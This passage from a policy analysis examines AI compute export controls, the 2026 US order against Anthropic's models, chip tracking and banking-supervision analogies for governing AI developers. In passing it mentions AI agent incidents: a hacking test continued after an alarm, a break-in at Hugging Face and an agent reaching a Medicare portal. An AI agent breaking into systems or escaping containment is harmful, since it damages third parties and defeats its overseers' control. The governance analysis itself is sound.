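Sending a controlled model's weights to any other country generally required a licence. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the control applied to closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold would have risen as developers published more capable open models, because there is little point in restricting a private model that is no better than one anybody can download. However, companies based in the United States or an allied country did not need a licence if they kept the weights in a facility that met American security standards.

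The department also claimed power over weights that had never been in the United States. If a foreign data centre used chips subject to American export rules to produce a controlled model, the weights needed an American licence too. An Emirati company that trained such a model in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips would have had to get a licence before sending it to Riyadh. The United States thus used the chips to claim jurisdiction over foreign training in which no American company took part, though it would have struggled to enforce the claim against a company that copied the weights secretly.

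The security standards required any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months to be a narrow, reviewed interface. The trillion-parameter model discussed earlier has two terabytes of weights, so the rule would have covered any connection carrying more than about 127 kilobytes per second, which is much slower than an ordinary office connection.

Validated providers also had to report twice a year on the chips at each facility, announce transfers between countries 60 days ahead and open their records to inspection.

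### The rule now in force

The November 2026 rule focuses more on who uses the chips than on where they are. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them abroad instead.

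A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is low enough to rule out most frontier training, because 750 chips need about a year to pass 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to pass 10^26, if each one performs 10^15 FLOP per second at peak and reaches 40% of that in training.

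A customer cannot avoid the rule just by renting 700 chips in each of several places, because the rule counts data centres that share work over a network together. It also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner of a foreign data centre must get permission before using installed chips for a restricted customer. A supplier must review how the data centre checks its customers, and a refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign.

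Part of the rule still depends on location. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients based in the United States are exempt, but that monthly reports are required. An American developer can therefore still train in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the department has removed the control on weights from its regulations.

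### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Five months earlier, the government had shown that it could restrict a model without a general control on weights. Export regulations allow the Commerce Department to tell a single company, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular item. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them.

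This went further than the 2025 Diffusion Rule, which did not restrict ordinary access to models over the internet, because customers receive answers, not the weights. The 2025 rule also exempted the permanent foreign staff of American and allied companies. Mayer Brown calls the extension of export controls to models and access to them unprecedented.

Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company that sells access through an app or another firm's software often doesn't know a user's nationality, so the only way it can quickly obey such an order is to block everyone. The department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to particular trusted partners.

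The controls lasted 18 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates their end to 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to a review of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards before the controls ended.

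Outsiders cannot easily judge whether those safeguards justified the change. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined the order, the government had not published it, and Anthropic had said only that the order cited "national security authorities". Other developers could not tell from it how to avoid similar treatment. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

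The episode is good evidence that a government can stop the worldwide deployment of a model without regulating where it was trained. Officials needed an American company that would obey an order and still controlled the weights. They did not have to enter a data centre or cut off its power. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have stopped others from running the model.

It is much weaker evidence of control over what happens before release, because an export control does not stop American employees in the United States from training or testing a model. An identical letter to OpenAI in early July would have done little to prevent the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, unless the foreign staff it excluded were essential to the work.

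### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025, the month it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both had been quota countries under the rule. The administration now planned to negotiate with each country individually.

Under the terms announced for the Emirates, American companies would operate the data centres, and the Emirati government would tighten its rules against diverting American chips. The Emirates also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals were conditional on the companies meeting security and reporting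 requirements.

These conditions combine the different kinds of rule. Requiring an American operator resembles a domestic-management rule that the United States applies abroad, while the security and reporting requirements apply to the buyer. The promise of matching investment has the same goal as the old percentage limits but is much less demanding. An Emirati investor has to match each unit of computing power at home with one in the United States, while the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have required an American provider to have 13 units elsewhere for each unit in the Emirates.

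If each chip has a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 40% of it, 35,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. Either company could therefore train a model above the American threshold on a single approval, unless its licence restricts what the chips may do. A cap on the number of chips would not prevent this, so American officials would have to know about the run.

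### Tracking chips

Any location rule depends on chips staying at their documented locations. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and includes provisions against Chinese companies using such chips remotely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of that bill 42 to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).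 A third bill, the Match Act, concerns the machines that make chips.

None of the three measures was law in early December, but all were close. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained all three. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include them in the final text that the two chambers were negotiating. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

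The length of the ban on Blackwell sales was not settled. Eastland says it lasts at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version that would make the ban on the most advanced chips permanent.

#### Locating a chip by its reply

One way to locate a chip is to measure how fast it replies to a message, a method the Diffusion Rule had suggested to some applicants. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip that takes t milliseconds puts the chip at a distance d of at most

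d ≤ 100t kilometres

A chip that responds to a trusted server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in China. A slow response proves much less, since a busy network can delay a response from a nearby chip. The test also assumes that the chip has a secret key nobody can copy to another device.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November, with its chief executive about to testify before the Senate, Nvidia announced that its foreign "neocloud" customers, which specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. The announcement makes the industry's objection hard to maintain, although it does not show that the software can withstand tampering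 by customers.

Tracking would help a regulator find a large foreign cluster and notice if a thousand chips went missing from it, but it would not show what the remaining chips were doing. The bill also does not require tracking for chips that stay in the United States.

### What foreign sites put at risk

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Middle East. The attacks cut power and triggered fire-suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) begins with these strikes and considers four dangers of foreign sites: theft, the host country's laws, dependence on the host, and physical attack.

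The paper is the start of a nine-month project and does not yet estimate how likely or severe any of these risks would be. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google has a direct interest in where it is allowed to build. The paper examines which work can safely go to which country and does not claim that foreign sites are generally unacceptable.

The risk of *physical attack* is the clearest reason to put data centres at home, or at least in a country far from any likely war. Brookings points out that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. A developer that keeps copies of its weights elsewhere would not lose its model, but it could lose months of work and chips that take a long time to replace. Damage to a single site matters more for training than for serving users, because another data centre with spare capacity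 can answer users' requests.

*Dependence* arises when work is difficult to move. If a developer relies on one Gulf cluster for its next model, the host government can threaten to interrupt the work during a dispute with Washington. A percentage limit addresses this fairly directly. Under the 7% limit, the provider with a million chips could lose everything in one quota country and keep 93% of its computing power. The limit would also have kept the largest runs out of those countries. A provider would have needed almost 2.9 million chips in total to place the 200,000-chip run from the earlier example in one of them.

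The host country's laws may give its officials access to data or let them alter how a data centre operates, even if the country is friendly. Keeping data centres at home removes this problem for the home government but leaves foreign regulators worse off.

Location rules make only some kinds of theft harder, so the argument about theft is weaker than it first looks. A foreign intelligence service can reach people and equipment more easily in its own country, and a location rule makes this harder by keeping weights elsewhere. But a thief can still take weights from a data centre in Texas by breaking in over the network or recruiting an engineer in California. The security standards in the Diffusion Rule addressed these routes better than its percentage limits on chip location did, and a government could apply such standards at home and abroad.

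### What it costs to build at home

Large AI data centres need reliable electricity, often gigawatts of it. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, a million chips draw 1.4 gigawatts. Moving the 250,000 chips in quota countries to the United States would require another 350 megawatts there. Brookings notes that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the country, and environmental reviews and shortages of equipment or skilled workers can cause further delay.

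Residents may also object to a data centre's electricity and water use, or to its effect on their utility bills. Some counties have already halted new construction, and bipartisan legislation to halt it statewide is advancing in some states. A federal requirement to train models domestically would increase demand for sites while some local governments are refusing them.

These drawbacks are easy to exaggerate. The United States currently gets power to new data centres faster than most countries, and developers increasingly avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants on site. Those plants still need gas turbines, which are in short supply. The Gulf's advantage comes partly from quick permits and cheap energy, and partly from governments willing to invest in the developers themselves.

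Keeping computing at home slows the service somewhat for foreign users. San Francisco is about 12,000 kilometres from Sydney, so a message takes at least 120 milliseconds to go there and back. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice. The delay is more awkward in a spoken conversation, and an agent that calls the model 200 times in a row would take at least 24 seconds longer. Customers whose governments require data to stay in their own country could not use the service at all.

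### Training at home, serving abroad

Only a rule on serving would impose those costs on users. They do not care where a company trained the model, so a rule limited to training would cost them nothing directly. The company would pay for it in dearer or later power. The benefits differ as well:

| Risk | Training at home | Serving from home too | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Keeps unfinished weights and training records out of foreign buildings | Also keeps finished copies out | Hacking and dishonest staff |
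| Host-state law | No host can inspect or halt a run | No host can demand users' records from a local server | Foreign conditions on sale |
| Dependence | No host can hold up the next model | No host can shut down the servers for the current one | Reliance on foreign chip factories |
| Physical attack | Keeps the training cluster away from foreign wars | Keeps the other servers away too | Sabotage or disaster at home |
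| Harm by the model itself | Little change | Little change | An agent can attack over the internet from anywhere |

The Diffusion Rule combines training at home or in allied countries with serving almost anywhere that meets a security standard. This seems sensible for a government worried about foreign interference, because it protects the largest and least replaceable clusters. But every foreign site that serves the model needs a copy of its weights, so dozens of copies of a widely used model may end up abroad over its life. A thief who stole any one of them would have the model, regardless of where the company trained it.

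The distinction between training and serving is also becoming harder to apply. Brookings counts inference for research, as well as training, as part of developing a frontier model. A developer could keep its training in its home country while thousands of agents do its research in a foreign data centre, which would formally count only as serving a model.

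## Local entities and accountable managers: the record in banking

A rule on where chips may be located does not determine who is accountable for the work done on them. Bank supervisors have faced the same problem with international banks since the 1970s. They have required foreign banks to set up local companies and, in Britain, have made named managers responsible for particular parts of a bank. Enough banks have failed since then to give some idea of where these requirements help.

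### A bank without a lead supervisor

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was run largely from London. Its holding company was in Luxembourg and its two main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, though it did little business in either place. The minister Anthony Nelson told the House of Commons (1992) that the Luxembourg subsidiary had 47 branches in 13 countries and the Cayman one had 63 in 28. Other parts of the group had 255 more offices.

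In 1983 the Basel Committee, a forum of central bankers and bank supervisors, made the authorities in a bank's home country responsible for supervising its worldwide business. Responsibility for BCCI therefore fell to Luxembourg's small banking regulator. GAO's *International Banking* (1994) quotes that regulator on the difficulty of supervising a group "98 percent of whose activities fell outside its jurisdiction". In 1985 the Luxembourg regulator told BCCI's other regulators that it could not supervise the group, and suggested that the bank set up a separate British company so that the Bank of England could take the lead. None of the regulators was prepared to take over. Instead, several of them formed a "College of Regulators" in 1987 to share information.

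Until that year BCCI also used different auditors for its two main subsidiaries, so it could move losses between them without either auditor seeing both sides. Regulators around the world seized the bank in July 1991, when it had $16 billion on its books. The fraud had harmed depositors in more than 60 countries.

BCCI had enough of a presence in London for the Bank of England to have acted much earlier than it did. Sir Thomas Bingham, the judge who led the official inquiry, concluded that if the Bank could not find out how a group did its business, it was obliged to refuse a licence. Nelson replied that nobody had concrete evidence of malpractice in 1979, when the Bank had to decide whether to license BCCI. A regulator without a clear view of a company will often lack the evidence to justify a refusal, because that evidence is part of what it cannot see.

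By 1976, New York's regulators had turned BCCI away because it had no suitable main regulator. But the Federal Reserve charged in 1991 that BCCI had since taken control of American banks through secret arrangements. Refusing a company entry therefore works only if someone also checks who owns the companies already in the market.

### The head-office rule and the Basel standards

Bingham's most important recommendation was to outlaw group structures that prevent supervisors from seeing how a bank does its business. He also wanted the EU to take a line about the location of a bank's head office from the preamble to its banking law and make it binding. Directive 95/26/EC (European Parliament and Council, 1995) did so by requiring a bank's head office to be in the same member state as its registered office. The directive's preamble adds that the bank must actually operate there. National Bank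 of Belgium's *Central administration in Belgium* explains that a bank's head office is where it takes its essential decisions, so an address with token staff isn't enough.

Under this rule, BCCI's Luxembourg bank would have had to move its decision-makers to Luxembourg or its registration to London. The directive also requires regulators to refuse a licence if a company's "close links" prevent effective supervision. A close link exists when one company controls another or holds at least 20% of its shares or voting rights.

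An AI developer could reproduce BCCI's structure fairly easily, with a registered office in one country, chips in a second and researchers in a third. A head-office rule would make the government where the researchers and managers work responsible for the whole company. That government seems a better choice than the one where the chips are, since a developer can rent chips elsewhere for its next model.

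The United States had already passed its Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in 1991. Before the Federal Reserve approves a foreign bank's new American branch, it must determine that the home supervisor oversees the bank's whole worldwide business. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) proposed a milder version for all countries:

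1. A capable home supervisor should oversee the whole group.
2. Home and host supervisors should both consent before a bank opens an office abroad.
3. The home supervisor should be able to collect information from foreign offices.
4. If these conditions are not met, the host can restrict the bank or keep it out.

A host can still admit such a bank if it takes on the supervision of the local offices itself.

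These standards had no legal force, and supervisors often did not know how well foreign supervisors did their jobs. Officials told GAO that they knew of at least one "other BCCI" still in business, whose expansion supervisors had agreed to limit. A law-review article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation. The Basle Committee (1996) later published 29 recommendations for overcoming problems supervisors had met in applying the standards.

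The main weakness of the head-office rule later became clear in Iceland. The country follows EU banking law, and its large banks had both their registered and head offices there, so everyone knew who the lead supervisor was. But the Basel Committee's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) describes such banks as having become too big for their home country to supervise effectively or rescue. A small country that attracted a frontier developer could have the same difficulty.

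If Europe applied the American test for foreign banks strictly to AI, it would shut out almost every leading model. The United States has no federal regulator with legal powers to supervise frontier developers, so a European regulator would have to supervise the companies itself, which is roughly what the AI Act has the European Commission do.

### Branches and subsidiaries

A bank can operate abroad through a branch or a subsidiary. A branch is legally part of the bank and has no separate capital, and the bank's home supervisor is mainly responsible for it. A subsidiary is a separate company that the bank owns. The host country licenses it and can require it to have its own capital and directors.

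Before 2008, British savers used both branches and subsidiaries of foreign banks. Kay, in *Do not depend on Otherland to apply the rules*, notes that Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, had a British branch, while its rival Kaupthing had a British subsidiary. Both banks collapsed in October 2008. The British regulator had only limited powers over Landsbanki's branch, according to *The Turner Review detailed assessment*, the law firm Travers Smith's account of the official review that followed. The government resorted to an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's assets in Britain, but it was able to transfer the internet savings accounts at Kaupthing's subsidiary to another bank on the day the subsidiary failed.

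Kay concludes that both systems failed, which is fair, since neither prevented the collapse. But the subsidiary gave British officials better options afterwards. The Turner Review recommended that host countries have the right to demand subsidiaries.

The location of a failed bank's assets can also affect how much each creditor recovers. The Basel Committee's *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992) compares the laws that applied to BCCI. American law gave creditors of an American branch first claim on the foreign bank's assets in the United States. Britain and Luxembourg treated the bank as one entity, so creditors everywhere shared what was left. A creditor in New York could therefore recover much more than one in London with the same claim.

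#### Lehman's London arm

Lehman Brothers' main London business was a subsidiary, a British company with British directors and a British licence. It still depended on its American parent for cash every day, according to CESR, then the committee of European securities regulators. The parent filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The London directors knew that no more cash would come, and put their company into administration (the British insolvency procedure) early that morning.

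The administrators went to court to recover $8 billion that had gone from London to Lehman's treasury in New York, as *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal* reports. No money came back, even to pay wages, according to *Lehman finds itself down then out*. Japan's regulator acted faster. On the day of the bankruptcy, it stopped Lehman from removing the remaining assets of its Japanese unit.

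British supervisors had little warning of Lehman's collapse. City A.M.'s *In the shadow of the Lehman Brothers collapse* quotes one of them as saying that they "were stunned at the speed it went". They had legal power over the London company and could give orders to its directors, but those directors did not control the cash the business needed to open on Monday morning.

Having a separate company did help the creditors in the end. The administrators paid ordinary creditors in full, with interest, because the company's own assets were worth more than its debts. The wind-down took just over 17 years, according to Financial News' *Lehman Brothers Europe racked up £667m in staff costs*.

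### Requiring capital and control to be local

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted foreign banks' local businesses to be able to survive without help from abroad. Before the crisis, some foreign banks had borrowed short-term dollars in the United States and sent them to their parents. When they could no longer borrow this way, they needed emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. In February 2014 the Federal Reserve required large foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under a single American holding company. The company must meet broadly the same capital and stress-test rules as an American bank of its size, although a 2018 law loosened some of them. It must also keep enough liquid assets in the United States to last 30 days. Branches stay outside the holding company and have a separate 14-day liquidity requirement.

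The EU adopted a similar requirement in 2019. A later EU rule concerns the clearing houses that guarantee derivatives trades. A London clearing house handles most euro interest-rate swaps, and since Brexit the EU has had less control over it. EU banks can still use London, but they must keep an account ready for use at a clearing house inside the EU so that they can move their trades at short notice.

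| Rule | Who it applies to | What must be local | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US holding-company rule | Foreign banks with $50 billion or more of US assets, excluding branches | A US holding company with its own capital and liquid assets | 1 July 2016 |
| EU intermediate-parent rule | Non-EU groups with at least two EU banks or investment firms and €40 billion or more of EU assets, including branches | An EU parent company for the EU subsidiaries; two in some cases | 30 December 2023 for groups already above the threshold in 2019 |
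| EU active-account rule | EU firms with large positions in certain euro and Polish zloty interest-rate derivatives | A working account at an EU clearing house; firms above €6 billion must also clear some representative trades there | June 2025 |

#### Has it made banks safer?

The American holding companies have given the Federal Reserve more control over foreign banks' American operations. In June 2018 it rejected the capital plan of Deutsche Bank's American holding company because of serious weaknesses in its data and planning, even though the company had enough capital to pass the numerical part of the stress test. The rejection allowed the Federal Reserve to restrict the company's payments to its German parent. Doing this with a collection of separate subsidiaries would have been much harder.

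There is also some evidence that subsidiaries are less exposed than branches to events in the parent bank's home country. In *On a Tight Leash*, Danisewicz, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2017) studied foreign banks in Britain whose home countries had raised capital requirements. Growth in lending to other banks fell about six percentage points more at branches than at subsidiaries. The finding applies to ordinary times, and a subsidiary might be less independent in a panic, as Lehman's was.

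No large foreign bank has yet failed in a way that properly tests the American rule. Credit Suisse came closest in March 2023, but the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS before its American subsidiary had to survive alone.

Credit Suisse's loss of about $5.5 billion on the investment firm Archegos two years earlier is less encouraging. The bank had booked the trades in its London subsidiaries, while staff in New York dealt with the client. Regulators in both countries had a local company to supervise, but they did not prevent the loss. In 2023 they fined the group $268.5 million in the United States and £87 million in Britain. AI developers could divide their work in a similar way, with one subsidiary renting the chips and another employing the people who decide what to run on them.

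#### Trapped capital

Capital that must stay in one country cannot cover losses in another. Suppose a bank has subsidiaries in two countries. Each has a 5% chance of losing $10 billion in a year, independently of the other, and the group has $10 billion of capital. If the bank can move its capital freely, it fails only when both subsidiaries make the loss:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If each country insists on keeping $5 billion, a single loss is enough to sink a subsidiary, and the chance of at least one failure is

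1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

The bank could avoid both kinds of failure by holding $10 billion in each country, but then it would need twice as much capital. Real losses are not independent, which reduces the benefit of pooling. *Bankers Without Borders?* (Cerutti, Ilyina and colleagues, 2010), an International Monetary Fund study that simulated losses at large European banking groups, similarly found that the groups needed substantially more capital when host countries stopped them from moving it between subsidiaries.

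Splitting up clearing is expensive for a similar reason. *The Cost of Clearing Fragmentation* (Benos, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compares dollar swaps cleared in London and Chicago. A dealer with opposite trades in the two places must post collateral for both, because neither clearing house counts the other's trades. The paper finds that dealers pass this cost on to customers in their prices.

A host country that requires a foreign bank's subsidiary to hold capital locally makes its own depositors safer, but may leave the parent bank with less to spare when another subsidiary gets into trouble. Host regulators still have reason to require it, because they answer to their own voters and saw what happened to Lehman's cash.

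### Making named people responsible

After the crisis, British regulators found it difficult to punish individual bankers because each could say that a committee or someone else had made the decision. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to establish in advance who is responsible for what. The regulator must approve each senior manager, and the bank must provide a statement of that manager's responsibilities and a map showing how all the managers' responsibilities fit together.

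The regulator can act against a senior manager if

- the bank broke a rule,
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

The regulator has to prove all three. The original legislation required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament reversed this in May 2016. Penalties include fines and bans from the industry. A separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, and nobody has been convicted of it.

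The regime also applies to managers who work abroad. An executive at a foreign parent company may need approval if they have significant influence over a British bank. Britain can ban that executive from running a British bank, but it would need foreign help to do much more.

The case most relevant to AI concerns TSB, a British bank then owned by Sabadell, a Spanish group. In April 2018 TSB moved its customer records to a new computer system built by another Sabadell company. The system broke down, and many customers could not use their accounts. The bank paid £48.65 million in fines. Five years after the failure, the regulator also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier was ready. He was held responsible even though a foreign affiliate had built the system.

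It is hard to tell how much the regime has improved behaviour. In the regulator's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect, but a bank is unlikely to tell its regulator that the regime has had no effect. There have been few fines, which could mean that managers are more careful or that cases are hard to prove.

A similar rule could have made a difference at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when on-call staff decided to let a hacking test continue after an alarm. A named executive who was personally responsible for containing test agents would have had a strong reason to decide in advance which alarms must stop a test. A regulator would also have known whom to call. The rule would not have helped anyone understand the agents' messages better, and it might have encouraged managers to produce paperwork to show that they had acted reasonably.

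### What could a government hold on to?

A bank subsidiary's capital is useful to a host country because creditors can claim it and the parent can't spend it elsewhere. A government could require AI developers to keep several kinds of assets within its jurisdiction, but none works quite like capital.

*Chips* are the most similar. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 200,000 chips in the earlier example are worth $6 billion, enough to cover a large fine. Seizing them would also stop whatever was running on them. But if the developer rents its chips, they belong to another company, and a government can only order that company to cut the developer off. A local reserve would also have a drawback similar to that of trapped capital. If ten countries each required a reserve of 20,000 chips, the developer would own 200,000 chips but could not easily use them for a single large training run.

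Weights are a poor substitute for capital because they can be copied. If Lehman had left $8 billion in London, New York would have had $8 billion less, but a developer that leaves a copy of its weights in London still has the model. British officials could use the copy to test the model without the developer's help, but it would not give them control over the other copies, and it would be one more copy to protect from theft.

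Records can also be copied, so a regulator can have training logs and incident reports on local servers instead of waiting for a foreign headquarters to send them. But the copies have to arrive continuously. A rule that lets a local office request records from headquarters after an incident would fail in the same way as Lehman's arrangements for cash.

*Staff who can halt a run* would be the most useful for preventing harm. They need working credentials as well as a job title. If headquarters in San Francisco can cancel the local manager's login, the regulator can blame the manager for a harmful run but can't rely on the manager to stop it. The EU's active-account rule requires banks to show that their fallback works before they need it. An AI regulator could similarly hold a drill every few months in which local staff stop a run without help from headquarters. The developer would reasonably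 worry that a foreign government might misuse this power, or that a hacker might steal the credentials. It would accept the power more readily if it covered only runs on chips in that country, rather than the developer's work everywhere.

A local office is of little use without any of these. OpenAI's employees in Australia did not know the details of the Medicare breach, so they depended on people in the United States, as Lehman's directors in London had.

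Capital can also compensate people after a failure, and AI developers could provide something similar through insurance or a deposit with the government. This would work for harms with a clear price, such as the cost of cleaning up after a break-in. It would do little to make up for a death, and a large enough disaster would exhaust any realistic deposit.

The analogy with banking is weakest on who gets hurt. A bank failure can spread, but most of the people with a direct claim on the bank are depositors, lenders and trading partners. A regulator can list them in advance and require capital in the countries where they are. An AI agent can harm people who have never dealt with its developer, in a country where the developer has no office. Australia could have required OpenAI to have a well-funded local company because OpenAI had customers there, but a country with no market worth serving could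 not have done so. Even in Australia, a local entity would not have stopped an agent running in America from reaching the Medicare portal.

### The AI Act's authorised representative

Since August 2025, Article 54 of the AI Act has required foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate. Such a representative is a much weaker version of a local entity. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

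The representative must

- verify that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation and met its other duties,
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market,
- give the European Commission's AI Office the information it requests to check compliance, and
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

The AI Office can address its questions to the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer. This gives the Commission an address, a file and someone who has agreed to answer, which solves the small problem Australia had when OpenAI and the government did not know whom to contact.

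The representative has no power over the developer's work, though. It cannot stop a training run or change a model, and Article 54 does not entitle it to visit a data centre. It needs no capital, and could be a law firm or a specialist company with several clients. The developer is liable for fines for breaching the rules on general-purpose models, so the Commission may still have to collect them abroad. The representative is less independent than a bank's subsidiary and does less business of its own than a branch.

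The representative's only real power is to resign. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking its duties, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Directive 95/26/EC gave bank auditors a similar duty to report certain serious problems to supervisors. But an auditor examines the bank's books, whereas a representative may see only the documents that the developer sends. The representative's duty to report would be more useful if it could also inspect incident logs and question staff.

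South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, similarly requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic agent, and it treats the agent's breaches of its duties as the company's own. The maximum fine for not appointing an agent is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is less than the price assumed above for one chip.

An AI regulator that wanted rules closer to those in banking could require the representative to be a subsidiary of the developer, with an approved manager, up-to-date incident records and a tested ability to stop local runs. The EU could make this a condition of access to its market, as it already does with Article 54. The EU would still have to rely on the developer's home government for anything that happened only on American servers.

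## Whether companies and activity move away

A rule that makes a company keep its chips, managers or records in one country also gives it a reason to work somewhere else. Opponents of such rules often warn that companies will leave, but that warning covers four quite different outcomes:

- *Emigration.* The company moves its headquarters, managers and most of its work to another country.
- *New capacity abroad.* The company stays but builds its next data centre elsewhere.
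- *Withholding a product.* The company stops selling something in the country that made the rule.
- *Growth of foreign rivals.* The company stays and complies, and competitors outside the rule take some of its business.

A regulator loses the most when a company emigrates, because the company's managers and records leave too. If a company only builds its new capacity abroad, the regulator can still give orders to its managers. Withholding a product mainly hurts customers. If foreign rivals grow, the regulator keeps its full power, but over a shrinking part of the industry.

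US chip export controls have already led Chinese AI companies to place a great deal of computing capacity abroad, though their headquarters stayed in China. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that these companies helped drive South-East Asia's data-centre boom by renting chips they could not import. AI companies also sometimes open foreign offices to reach customers rather than to escape rules. The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* reports that more than 40 AI companies, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, opened or announced offices in Singapore in 2026. Singapore's main attraction is as a base for selling to the rest of Asia.

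Companies have also withheld products. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU for almost four months in 2023 while the Irish privacy regulator asked questions about it. In 2024 Meta did not offer European companies its new Llama models that could read images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Neither ChatGPT nor Anthropic's Claude is offered in Hong Kong, and Anthropic cites legal, regulatory and security risks. Threats to withdraw are less reliable evidence than actual withdrawals. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and within days he said it had no plans to leave.

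### When moving pays

Let k be the yearly cost of the rule that a company would escape by moving, L the yearly profit it would lose with its old customers, suppliers and investors, and M the one-off cost of the move. If the company expects the rule to last T years, moving pays when

T × (k − L) > M

If the developer with 200,000 chips from the earlier example files 100 reports a year at $50,000 each, k is $5 million a year. If moving left the chips idle for 60 days, the idle time alone would cost $576 million at two dollars per chip-hour. The developer would need 115 years to recover that cost by avoiding the reports, even if it lost no customers.

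A licensing rule could change the result. If a new model adds $12 billion a year to profits, a rule that delays it by a month costs the developer $1 billion, which is more than the cost of the idle chips. Moving abroad saves this money only if the developer escapes the rule by doing so. If the licence is a condition of selling in the country, a company that moves still needs one to sell there, so moving saves nothing and k is zero.

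Finance shows what happens when moving is cheap. M is often close to zero there, because a bank can move a deposit or contract by recording it in another office's books.

### How dollars went to London

From the 1930s, American law banned banks from paying interest on current accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the interest they paid on savings. Banks also had to hold part of each deposit in reserves that earned no interest. These rules did not apply to dollars deposited in London, which became known as Eurodollars.

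*The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* (Schenk, 1998) traces the market to Midland Bank, which in 1955 was paying 1⅞% on 30-day dollar deposits when the American ceiling for such deposits was 1%. British officials noticed and chose not to stop the practice.

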